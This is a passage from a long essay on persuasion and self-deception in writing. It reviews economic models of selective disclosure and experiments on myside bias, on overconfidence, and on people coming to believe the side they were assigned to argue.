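4. Finally the seller with a single apple labels the box, and only empty boxes are left unlabelled. Buyers are now right to assume that an unlabelled box is empty.

Economists call this process unravelling. It also applies to vague labels. "At least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

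Grossman also gives a more general argument that needs no sequence of steps. If sellers with two different qualities make the same statement, buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay a price between what the two products are worth. The seller of the better product would earn more by revealing its exact quality. So in equilibrium, where no seller could gain by changing its statement, sellers of different quality make different statements, and buyers can work out the quality from the statement.

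Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The salesman could always report everything, so any other report he chooses must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands how the salesman chooses his reports is right on average, so the reports can't make him too optimistic on average. Every report must therefore leave the buyer exactly as optimistic as full disclosure would.

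In the diamond example, a second arguer protected the reader, but here one self-interested seller ends up revealing everything without being legally required to. Milgrom and John Roberts compare the two kinds of protection in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They conclude that a sophisticated, well-informed reader who knows what the writer wants may not need competing writers. If the reader lacks this knowledge or sophistication, competition generally isn't enough to bring out all the relevant information, though it can be if the writers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

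### The conditions for unravelling

The argument needs several assumptions, and an ordinary essay breaks most of them.

- The writer can't lie. Grossman assumes that anyone can check a statement afterwards at no cost.
- Telling the whole truth costs the writer nothing, and the reader can take it all in.
- The writer has the information, and the reader knows this.
- The reader can tell when something is missing. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".
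- The reader knows which conclusion the writer favours.
- The reader works out what silence means, and the writer expects this.

The assumption that the writer has the information matters a great deal. Suppose half of the apple sellers have never counted their apples. An unlabelled box may come from one of them, so a rational buyer should expect it to hold about 41 apples. Sellers who know they have 41 or fewer can stay silent and pass for sellers who never counted. Economists since Ronald Dye in 1985 have used models of this kind to explain why some concealment survives even among rational people. Essay readers face the same problem, because a writer who left out contrary evidence looks just like one who never looked for any.

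Limited space also prevents unravelling. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's data. In equilibrium the salesman reports the most favourable data, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. The salesman hides a lot, but the buyer isn't fooled, because the buyer knows how many pieces of data there are.

### How sceptical readers are in the laboratory

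Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game. A sender could reveal or withhold private information, and a receiver acted on whatever the sender revealed. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Unravelling therefore stopped partway, as it should when buyers keep paying for apples they can't see.

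Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, added a limit on how much evidence the sender could show. They recruited 414 students in New York and gave each a fixed role as sender or receiver for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew some balls from it, each marked A, B, C or D. A ball from the red urn had a 45% chance of being an A, 25% of being a B, 20% of being a C and 10% of being a D. For the yellow urn, the chances were 10%, 20%, 25% and 45%. The sender saw the urn and all the balls, then showed the receiver up to one ball or up to three, depending on the group. The receiver stated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more the higher this figure was, and receivers earned more the closer it was to the truth.

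Both players knew how many balls the computer had drawn, and that number determines how much an A ball should change the receiver's belief. If the A ball was the only one drawn, the receiver should move from 50% to 82%. If the sender picked it from ten balls, the receiver should move only to 60%, because even the yellow urn produces at least one A in ten draws 65% of the time. If the sender picked it from fifty balls, the receiver should stay at about 50%.

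The table shows what senders did in each of the six groups. The average grade counts A as 4, B as 3, C as 2, and D or a missing ball as 1. The last column gives the correlation that the theory predicts between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate, where 1 would mean that receivers always learned the truth and 0 that they learned nothing.

| Balls the sender could show | Balls drawn | Share of the allowed balls that senders showed | Average grade (theory) | Predicted correlation |
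|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 2.31 (2.57) | 0.48 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 3.63 (3.83) | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 3.61 (4.00) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 2.27 (2.52) | 0.70 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 3.24 (3.52) | 0.85 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 3.54 (3.98) | 0.24 |

Senders often kept quiet about bad balls when they could show every ball, but they rarely stayed silent when there were more balls than they could show, because they nearly always had something good to show. Requiring those senders to show as many balls as they were allowed would have changed little. Similarly, an editor who asks a writer for three pieces of supporting evidence will usually get them, whether or not the claim is true. Asking how many pieces the writer looked at would be more useful.

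Selection can improve communication. When the sender shows three balls, the predicted correlation is higher if they pick from ten balls than if they have only three. One reason is that a weak selection from a large pool is very revealing. Suppose a sender has ten balls, may show one, and shows a B. A randomly drawn B slightly favours red. But if this B was the best of ten, none of the ten was an A, which is over a hundred times as likely with the yellow urn as with the red one, so the receiver should put the chance of red below 1%.

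One participant in *Against the Bottom Line*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, makes the same point about arguments, noting that if a known advocate searches for a proof and finds none, the listener should become less confident in the claim. This works only if the listener knows that the advocate searched hard and the advocate shows the best evidence available, which some people don't. Farina and colleagues found that a minority of senders avoided showing good balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they disliked deceiving people. These senders made the messages more informative than the theory predicted.

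Receivers became more sceptical as the number of balls rose, but their estimates were still too high in all six groups. They were fairly accurate when nobody had selected the evidence. Their errors were larger when senders had concealed or selected some of it, and about the same size in both cases. Selection caused more error overall because it was far more common than concealment.

Laboratory results probably overstate how well readers handle one-sided evidence. After every round, players saw the urn's true colour and all the balls that had been available to the sender, and the results come from the last 15 rounds, after plenty of practice. Receivers also knew how many balls there were. Farina and colleagues told them this so that any mistakes would not come from wrong beliefs about the number, and they acknowledge that real readers often do not know it. A newspaper reader seldom finds out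 how many stories the editor rejected or whether the impression they gained was true.

Receivers also seem to miss what partial disclosure implies. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders could disclose one attribute or two. With two, senders revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of an omitted attribute, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

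### What an omission costs the writer

An arguer for box B again has ten signs, four for B and six for A. A trusting reader gives B a 31% chance after seeing all ten signs and an 84% chance after seeing only the four, so leaving out the six gains the arguer 53 percentage points. A sceptical reader knows that there are ten signs and assumes that any missing one favours A, so hiding the six leaves their estimate at 31%.

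The sceptical reader also counts careless omissions against the writer's case. If six signs favour B and the writer mentions only four, this reader again puts the probability of B at 31%, when the full evidence supports 69%. A writer with such a reader has a reason to find all ten signs and account for each, and will learn where the evidence points by doing so. Experimenters have tested the separate question of whether real readers find an argument more persuasive when it deals with the contrary signs.

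Scepticism can be unfair to honest writers, though. If only four signs existed and all of them favour B, the probability of B is 84%, but a reader who imagines six more that count against B will put it at 31%. Writers can help by saying how many signs there were and how they chose the ones they listed. Readers may not be able to verify this, but it is a specific claim that someone could later show to be false.

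It is less clear that writers should avoid starting from a conclusion. The opening post of *Against the Bottom Line* objects that nobody can argue without one, because an argument needs a direction. Its author reaches a conclusion by intuition, looks for reasons to support it, and then checks them, and thinks bias does most of its harm during the checking. Several people replied that a conclusion is a bottom line in Yudkowsky's sense only if the writer refuses to change it. One of them described a hard decision in which they picked an option almost at random and spent hours defending it in their head against family, friends and colleagues. This was exhausting, so they tried defending the other option, found that easier, and switched. They had worked backwards from a conclusion, but their reasoning could still overturn it. Whether it can seems the right test, and a writer who starts from a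 question may still fail it.

A writer's most trusting reader is probably the writer. Authors know what they left out of the text, but much of the filtering happens earlier, when they decide which signs to look at, and people working alone tend to look for reasons on their own side. Such an author never sees the six signs for A. They have four true signs for B, don't know that anything is missing, and have no reason to distrust a list they compiled themselves, so they sincerely arrive at 84%.

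Yudkowsky gives the example of a car owner whose brakes squeal but who doesn't want to pay for new ones, and so looks for reasons the car might not need repairing. The owner has already decided by following a rule, never to repair anything expensive, and how well the decision turns out depends on that rule. Reasons found afterward can't improve the decision, even if they are all true.

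## Writing to convince yourself

An author can find four true signs for box B and reach 84% confidence in it without lying to anyone. This may be the normal outcome when authors write only for themselves and want to settle their doubts in favour of a conclusion. The argument that such writing amplifies bias has four premises.

1. People find reasons for their own side more easily than reasons against it.
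2. They judge their own reasons less strictly than other people's.
3. Coming up with reasons for a view makes them more confident in it.
4. They do not allow for having searched on one side only.

If all four premises are true, people who write out why they are right will usually end up more certain than they were when they started, whether or not they are right. Each premise has some experimental support, but the evidence that giving reasons raises confidence is weaker than it first looks.

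### Finding reasons for one side

*Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) describes twelve experiments on everyday reasoning that Perkins ran in the 1980s. The report may contain the first use of the term "myside bias", the tendency to find, and to rate highly, reasons for the view one already holds. In one experiment, 20 high-school students gave a snap judgement on a political question, such as one about freezing nuclear weapons, and then listed their thoughts about it. Perkins told them to show good thinking, not to persuade anyone. They averaged 3.45 arguments for the side they had picked and 0.73 for the other.

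A lopsided list doesn't show bias by itself, because someone who had weighed the evidence and found most of it on one side would write one too. An interviewer then asked the students general questions, which gave no help with the topic, and pressed them for more arguments on both sides. On average, they came up with 3.8 more for their own side and 4.9 more for the other. Each student also picked the two strongest arguments on each side. On average, 1.55 of the two for the opposing side had come up only after prompting, compared with 0.38 of the two for their own. So the students had mostly left out what they considered the other side's best arguments.

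Perkins saw the same pattern in larger groups. First-year law students gave 4.1 arguments for their own side and 0.9 for the other, and a year of law school didn't noticeably change this. Two semesters of debating taught high-school students to give one more argument for their own side but no more for the other, although debaters have to be ready to argue either. A four-week course in which students practised finding reasons against their own position led them to give 1.1 more arguments for the other side.

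Intelligence didn't help students argue the other side either. Among 99 college and graduate students, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test gave more arguments for their own side (a correlation of 0.37) but no more for the other (−0.08). Perkins did not find the correlation with own-side arguments among 36 high-school students, and could not explain why.

### Judging one's own reasons

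Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, got people to reject arguments they had written a few minutes earlier. They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems online. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and another person's answer and explanation, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented the participant's real answer and explanation as someone else's, and the reminder showed an answer the participant had never given.

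When the researchers described the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Among the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones, so they were not just dismissing every argument attributed to someone else.

In a second experiment, 174 people first gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then wrote an explanation and could change their answer while writing. Only 23 of 164 did, and they abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones. Participants were later shown one of their own explanations as if someone else had written it. Those who didn't notice rejected 58% of these explanations, and again they rejected more of the wrong ones (69%) than the right ones (43%).

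The researchers left out everyone who had noticed the swap, and Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that these people tended to have done well on the problems. In the first experiment, 64% of those with the right answer noticed, compared with 41% of those with a wrong one. The remaining participants may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention doesn't easily explain why they rejected more of the bad arguments than the good ones, but the result describes only about half the participants, probably the less careful half. Both experiments also came from one team and used logic puzzles, in which participants had little at stake.

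The swap made participants think both that the argument was someone else's and that they had given a different answer, so they now disagreed with the argument's conclusion. Trouche and colleagues think that disagreement matters a great deal, because people check arguments only superficially, whether their own or someone else's, when they already accept the conclusion. If that is right, an author gains little by showing a draft to a friend who shares the same opinion. An author who could seriously consider the opposite conclusion might check the draft more strictly, even without a second reader.

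### Reasons and confidence

The best-known experiment on the premise that giving reasons raises confidence does not support it as stated. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. People are usually overconfident on questions like these, and answers they call 90% certain are right only about 75% of the time.

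Two hundred volunteers answered 30 questions, then 30 more for which some wrote down the best reason for the answer they had chosen, some the best reason against it, and some one of each. Writing a reason in favour had no effect. Writing a reason against made people's estimates of the probability that they were right significantly more accurate, while writing one of each helped a little, but not significantly. Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing a supporting reason made no difference because people already think of one when they judge how sure they are.

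Writing an essay involves much more than giving one reason for a quiz answer, and thinking for longer does seem to strengthen some opinions. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, asked 64 students to rate imaginary people from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly), based on four or eight adjectives. The students then saw four of the descriptions again. After each one, they spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or filling in an unrelated questionnaire, then rated the person again. The new rating was further in the direction they already leaned 52% of the time after thinking and 39% after the questionnaire.

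All of this difference came from students who had seen only four adjectives. Tesser and Cowan argue that thinking adds beliefs that fit the first impression, and that this is easier when one knows little. But when the students listed their thoughts about each person, those who had spent the time thinking did not list more thoughts that fitted their first impression. Tesser and Cowan attribute this to the listing task, which had no time limit, but their explanation still lacks direct support.

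Later research suggests that opinions do not often become extreme in this way. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that few people moved from a moderate opinion to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. It distinguishes them from people who started out neutral and formed a moderate opinion. That second change matters for a writer too, because forming an opinion simply by dwelling on a question also increases confidence in a way the evidence may not justify.

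*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to testing whether giving reasons has an effect of its own. The researchers asked 140 people at Lund University how far they agreed with 12 political statements, using a tablet that secretly moved two of the answers to the other side of the scale. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant, including the two altered ones. Half of the participants only read out their position, while the other half also explained why they held it.

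Participants corrected about half of the alterations and accepted the rest as their own opinions. A few minutes later they rated the same statements again on paper. They now took the opposite side from their original one on 73% of the altered answers they had accepted, compared with 11% of the unaltered answers. A week later the figures were 41% and 12%. People who had only read out an altered answer moved about 17 points further on a 100-point scale than people who had corrected theirs, and people who had also explained the answer moved nearly 10 points further still. The researchers repeated the experiment with 232 people and got the same pattern.

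The extra 10 points may not all come from the explaining. Participants who had to explain corrected somewhat more of the alterations (53% against 44%), although this could be chance. If explaining led people with firm opinions to notice the alterations, those who still accepted them would already have had opinions that were easier to change. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, explaining made no significant difference in the first experiment.

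Giving reasons for an opinion probably strengthens it modestly, particularly if it is loosely held. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that simply expressing an attitude repeatedly also makes it more extreme, which might matter to a writer who redrafts an essay many times. But none of these experiments asked people to write an essay for themselves, so the size of the effect on writers is a guess.

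### The discount that writers don't make

Koriat and colleagues' other main experiment is more informative about how people treat contrary evidence. Sixty-eight people each listed every reason they could think of for and against both answers to ten questions, rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7, and then chose an answer and gave a probability. Their probabilities were much better than those they had given for ten earlier questions without listing reasons, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they called at least 90% certain.

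However, their confidence varied from question to question only with the reasons that favored the answer they chose. It had a correlation of 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer and 0.37 with that of the reasons against the rejected one, but only 0.03 with the reasons for the rejected answer and zero with the reasons against the chosen one. People had just written down and rated these contrary reasons, yet they gave them no weight when deciding which answers to be surest of. Writing them down seems to have made people more cautious about all their answers equally.

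People who ignore contrary reasons on the page in front of them are unlikely to allow for reasons they never looked for. *Known Unknowns* (2015) notes that much research attributes overconfidence to seeking or overweighting known evidence for a favoured hypothesis, and proposes that people also neglect the evidence they are missing. Participants became less overconfident when they listed what they did not know before stating their confidence.

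A simple calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose each side of a question has five signs, and each sign multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of its side, as with the boxes. Perkins's students gave nearly five arguments for their own side for every one against, so suppose a writer finds all five favourable signs and only one unfavourable one. For the last row of the table, I also assume that a lenient writer treats each favourable sign as if it doubled the odds, which is an invented figure.

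| What the writer does | Odds for the conclusion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs all ten signs | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Finds five signs for it and one against | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| Also gives the contrary sign no weight | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| Also overrates the five favourable signs | 32 to 1 | 97% |

Writers could correct most of the error by remembering which side they favoured and estimating how much contrary evidence a fair search would have found. A sceptical reader makes this adjustment for someone paid to argue a side, but writers see no reason to make it for themselves.

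Researchers still disagree about how much everyday overconfidence comes from one-sided reasons, and their explanations of overconfidence "diverge considerably" (Sieck, 2007). Juslin, Winman and Olsson argue that researchers have exaggerated overconfidence, partly by choosing questions on which ordinary knowledge misleads people. Koriat and colleagues' questions included at least one that only 32% of an earlier group had answered correctly, worse than guessing. Juslin and colleagues' objection affects estimates of how overconfident people are in general, but is less of a problem for comparisons between people who answered similar questions with and without writing down reasons.

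The benefit of writing down contrary reasons is less dependable than the 1980 experiments suggest. Outside the laboratory, Goodman-Delahunty (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked lawyers how likely they were to achieve a goal they had set for a coming case. Some of them also wrote down reasons why they might fail, but their predictions were no better calibrated. Perhaps someone who has worked on a case for months learns little from listing one more weakness, or perhaps the exercise helps mainly with trivia questions.

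### Reasoning that evolved for argument

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber propose that people reason like this because reasoning evolved for arguing with others, which means finding reasons that will convince them and checking the reasons they offer.

On this account, bias towards one's own side helps a speaker win the listener over. Weak opening arguments are useful too, because they take little effort. If the listener accepts one, the speaker doesn't need to find a better one, and if not, the listener's objection shows which part to repair. Listeners have to be stricter because a bad argument could mislead them. People who write only for themselves argue as speakers do, but have no listener to object. The theory also predicts that people will reason better in groups than alone.

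Several of the findings above fit this theory. Perkins's more intelligent students used their ability to support their own side, and people judged an argument more strictly when it was presented as someone else's. Mercier helped run the swapped-argument experiments, and he and his colleagues interpreted the results this way.

One objection to the theory is that a good persuader should anticipate counterarguments. A student who can think of hardly any arguments for the other side is badly prepared to argue with someone who holds it. The theory's answer is that speakers in a conversation get more than one chance to make their case. This is reasonable for conversation, and it would also explain why people write poor essays, since no one interrupts a writer. But it is less clear why evolution would not have favoured people who could anticipate a reply or two when the listener was important.

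A second objection is that the bias appears even when people have nothing to argue about. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers relied on reasons for their chosen answer when the subject was the Sabines. They also found more reasons for the answers than against them (18.3 versus 13.4 per person), whichever answer they later chose. If people more readily recall whatever fits the idea they have in mind, that would explain both results without appealing to persuasion.

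The theory may also understate how well people reason alone. Perkins's students produced balanced lists using only what they already knew, once someone had asked them general questions, and mathematicians often find errors in their own proofs. Defenders of the theory can plausibly reply that these people have learned to play the listener themselves, but a theory that counts successful solitary thought as an internal conversation is hard to refute.

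Listeners may also not be impartial. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that who makes an argument affects how hard people try to understand it, but not how they judge it if they try equally hard. In their example, a scoundrel's mathematical proof convinces competent readers as well as an honest person's does. In their own test, people seemed to rate arguments the same whether or not they trusted the source. But in Inglis and Mejia-Ramos's experiment, a famous name raised mathematicians' ratings of informal arguments, and most essays consist of informal arguments.

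If people look for arguments on only one side, judge them leniently and never correct for this, they will end up too confident, whatever the evolutionary reason. The case against writing to convince yourself therefore holds even if the theory is false. The theory matters more for choosing a remedy, because it suggests that authors should look for someone who disagrees with them instead of trying harder on their own.

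### Finding out what you don't understand

Many writers would say the argument so far leaves out the main benefit of writing, which is that it shows them what they have not understood. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied something like this in 2002 by asking people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then having them write detailed, step-by-step explanations of how the devices work. Afterwards people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called their earlier confidence an illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures such as baking biscuits, probably because people can easily tell whether they know those.

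Writing made these people less confident, but they were writing explanations, while the other people were giving reasons for their opinions. A reason can be a single sentence, and it is easy to be satisfied with that, but an explanation of a zip has to get from the slider to the closed teeth, so a writer will notice on reaching a step they don't know.

John Wentworth, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, also recommends a way of writing meant to keep authors honest about their opinions. In *How To Write Quickly While Maintaining Epistemic Rigor* (2021), he advises people who are unsure of an idea to work out why they currently believe it and describe that accurately, rather than look for citations to justify it. He isn't against research, but he thinks people can publish without it if they say how they reached their view. He regards arguing one side to persuade readers as a bad habit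 that people learn at school.

He mainly argues that how much confidence a claim deserves depends on how its author arrived at it. He once looked up the peak populations of premodern empires and found that most of the big ones stopped at about 60 to 80 million people. He then checked when the United States had reached that size and found it was around the 1890 census, which officials had to automate because they expected a hand count to last until the next census. This suggested to him that empires had run into a limit on how much information they could process.

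Wentworth has little confidence in the theory because he thought of it only after seeing the figures. If he had predicted that countries must automate their administration at the size where old empires stalled, the same figures would have strongly confirmed the theory. An essay that presented the theory first and the census as evidence for it would be accurate in every detail, but it would lead readers, and eventually its author, to believe the theory far too strongly.

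This advice deals with one of the four premises quite well. Writers who report how they searched let readers discount a one-sided search, and are more likely to notice the one-sidedness themselves. The advice does less to improve the search itself, because someone who looked only for favourable signs can describe this faithfully and still not know what signs they missed.

A more serious difficulty is that people may not know why they believe things. The participants in Lund who explained their altered answers were doing roughly what Wentworth recommends, because the experimenter had asked why they held the opinion, but they gave reasons for opinions they had never expressed. Strandberg and colleagues note that in earlier experiments of this kind, these explanations did not differ in content or emotion from people's explanations of their real choices.

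Wentworth's example avoids much of this problem because it consists of events. He looked up one set of numbers, had a thought, and checked a date. A writer can record events like these as they happen or check them against notes. "I believe this because I value fairness" is much harder to check, and a person could sincerely write it about either side of a question. His advice probably works best for beliefs with a traceable history, and worst for long-standing political or moral opinions.

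### Settled and open questions

Both sides can be right if they are talking about different kinds of writing. Some writing defends a settled conclusion, and every paragraph has to support it. In other writing the conclusion is still open, and the author would change it if drafting exposed problems with it. The four premises mostly describe the first kind, while Rozenblit and Keil's explanations and Wentworth's advice belong to the second. *Message-induced polarization and depolarization* (2005), a doctoral dissertation, reports a similar split in the research on self-persuasion. Simply thinking about a subject tends to make attitudes more extreme, while analysing one's reasons tends to moderate them, though both effects may depend on traits such as dogmatism.

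Perkins recruited 39 adults who were facing a difficult decision about something like work, health or family, and asked them to write out their thinking on that decision and on the nuclear freeze. On average, 71% of a person's arguments about the freeze supported the side they took. For the personal decision the figure was 56%, which was not significantly different from an even split. The same people could therefore reason much more evenly about a question they had not settled.

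But Perkins had deliberately looked for people who were struggling to decide, and he points out that those who make important decisions one-sidedly don't feel they are having trouble. His participants had also spent an average of 125 hours thinking about their own decision, compared with about 10 on the freeze. Being undecided may lead people to see both sides, but doing so also keeps them undecided.

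Delaying a written choice is not enough to keep a question open. Koriat and colleagues asked another 44 people to write one reason for each answer before choosing between them, and the probabilities they gave for being right were no more accurate than usual. They could have chosen silently before writing anything. When people had already chosen and wrote one reason for their answer and one against it, the reason against often did little more than qualify the reason in favour. Essay writers do the same when they admit that a point is "not always" true and then move on. The people who did improve were asked either to write only a reason against their answer or to list every reason they could on both sides.

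Whether authors feel open-minded seems to matter less than how hard they look for contrary reasons. Perkins found that asking for more reasons on both sides raised the average number of opposing reasons from 0.8 to 2.0, while pressure from an interviewer had raised it from 0.7 to 5.6. But only 3 of the 20 students the interviewer pressed changed sides. Five others changed how confident they were, four of them becoming more confident.

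Research on political opinions shows a similar gap between learning something from writing and changing one's mind. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who explained step by step how a policy would work felt that they understood it less and became more moderate about it. People who listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate, as the distinction between open and settled writing would predict. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021 with about 1,050 people, writing an explanation again made people feel that they understood the policy less, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before.

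## Coming to believe the side you were asked to argue

People who have to argue for a position tend to move towards it themselves, even when somebody else chose it. Psychologists call this shift self-persuasion. Having readers who might object, which a person writing alone lacks, isn't enough to prevent it.

The best evidence comes from experiments that assign sides at random. Otherwise, people mostly argue for what they already believe, so comparing their beliefs shows little about how arguing changes them. A random draw is no evidence about which side is true, because it is equally likely to give someone the true side or the false one. Two large groups who draw opposite sides of many questions start with the same average beliefs, and should end with the same ones if both allow for having looked mainly at one side. If their beliefs diverge, the need to argue must have caused it.

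### Improvised speeches

In the 1950s, Irving Janis and Bert King had people improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with, and the speakers' private opinions moved towards that view. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, report that these speakers' opinions changed more than those of people who only listened to a speech, or who read out a prepared one and concentrated on delivery.

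Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments and rehearsing them. This is plausible, because speakers who make up their own arguments can choose ones they find convincing, and people judge their own reasons leniently. But Festinger and Carlsmith called the evidence for this explanation "not altogether conclusive" and set out to test a rival one.

### A dollar for saying it was fun

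Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) holds that people who say something they don't believe feel an uncomfortable conflict, which they can reduce by changing their belief. A good outside reason for saying it, such as a large payment, also reduces the conflict. The theory therefore predicts, oddly, that people paid less to make a false statement will come to believe it more.

Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students at Stanford spend an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then hired some of them, for either $1 or $20, to tell the next participant, who was really an assistant, that the tasks were fun. Later, an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who had not been hired gave an average rating of −0.45,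 those paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged 1.35.

If thinking up arguments had caused the change, the students paid $1 should have argued harder. Two raters who did not know how much each student was paid scored recordings of the conversations, and the students paid $20 scored slightly higher on every measure.

The experiment was small, though, with 20 students in each group after the researchers dropped 11. Seven of those 11 came from the $1 group, including two who had told the woman the truth and one who turned the job down. Dropping people who won't go along with a lie probably leaves a group that is easier to persuade.

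### Five minutes in favour of higher fees

A much larger experiment found that writing an argument changes opinions, but did not find the pattern that dissonance theory predicts. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 participants through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most places the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which students strongly opposed, rating it 1.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 9.

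The researchers told participants that a university committee was considering the rise and would read their arguments. Two groups then had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour of it. The experimenter stressed to one of these groups that they were free to refuse and had them sign a form saying so, but simply told the other group to begin. A third group suggested other topics for the committee to look into.

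Support for the fee rise went up by 1.00 points among students who were free to refuse to argue for it and by 0.97 among those who were not. It also went up by 0.47 among students who wrote about other topics, perhaps because people who start near the bottom of a scale can move only upwards. So arguing for the rise added about half a point, and being free to refuse made almost no difference, although students in the free-choice group felt much freer. Decades of research on dissonance had treated free choice as essential. The 1983 study that Vaidis and colleagues based theirs on had reported a very large effect of choice, with ten people in each group.

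Students who wrote in favour of the rise felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other topics, as dissonance theory predicts. But the more uncomfortable they felt, the less they supported the rise afterwards. This is only weak evidence against dissonance, because the students who hated the idea most would probably have felt worst and changed their minds least anyway. Vaidis and colleagues think that the conflict between belief and essay may be enough to cause dissonance without free choice. They also accept that the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons. Self-persuasion seems the simpler explanation, since it never predicted that choice would matter.

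The writers still opposed the rise, with an average of about 2.6 out of 9. It isn't clear that they were wrong to soften their views. Someone who had never wondered why a university might need more money could reasonably become less opposed after five minutes' thought. The experiment can't separate that kind of change from bias because nobody wrote for the opposite side of the same question.

### Drawing a side before a debate

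Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. Most of the debaters were students, and they had over two years' experience on average. In each round they learned the topic, drew a side at random, and had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. They then debated for an hour.

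Just before and just after the debate, the debaters answered three kinds of question. They gave the probability that a factual statement was true, where the statement would help one side if true. For example, in a debate about whether to regret free movement within the European Union, the statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated how likely the proposition (the side arguing for the motion) was to win most of the other debates on the same topic. Finally, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected to the topic.

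The researchers rewarded accuracy with a chance to win a prize. That chance fell with the square of a debater's error, so someone who gave a statement a 70% probability had a 91% chance of the prize if it was true and a 51% chance if it was false. This meant debaters could expect to do best by reporting what they believed.

Before they knew the topics, debaters who would draw opposite sides had the same average beliefs about the facts. The table shows how far apart the two sides' beliefs were later.

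| Gap between the two sides | After preparing | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that suit the proposition (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Belief that the proposition will win elsewhere (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donation that suits the proposition (−4 to +4) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Fifteen minutes of preparation were enough to make the two sides differ clearly in their factual beliefs and confidence, before anyone had given a speech. The difference in donations was small enough to be due to chance before the debate, but probably not after it.

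A gap of 7 points is modest. If neutral people would have given a statement a 50% chance, one side gave it about 53.5% and the other 46.5%. People behaved as if being assigned a side were evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15, when the correct ratio was 1. By comparison, each sign on the diamond boxes had a ratio of 1.5.

The gap in factual beliefs also varied widely by topic. It was more than three times the average when the topic was hiring private military companies to fight terrorism. On two of the 15 topics that Schwardmann and colleagues list, the gap was reversed, and on one of those it was about as large as the average gap. A gap in factual beliefs did not predict a gap in confidence on the same topic.

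The average effect across the three outcomes was 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 across seven earlier laboratory studies. Part of the difference comes from including the donations, since the gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. Schwardmann and colleagues also suggest that journals favour large effects and that laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easy to sway. Both seem likely, which is a reason to trust the smaller figure more.

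### An hour of opposing arguments

The gaps did not clearly close after the debate, even though both sides had heard the same speeches. The gap in factual beliefs shrank by about 2 points, which could be chance. The researchers asked about confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the gap had already been about 7 points beforehand, so the gap in confidence did not really grow by the 2 points the table might suggest. The study had a good chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, but could easily have missed a smaller drop.

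Debaters at the online tournaments took in the other side's arguments but still held to their own position. The average number of opposing arguments they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5, and the share of the arguments they named that favored their own side fell from 57% to 54.5%. When the researchers asked the original factual questions again on the second day, about 80% of the gap between the two sides remained, although the debaters had argued about other topics since.

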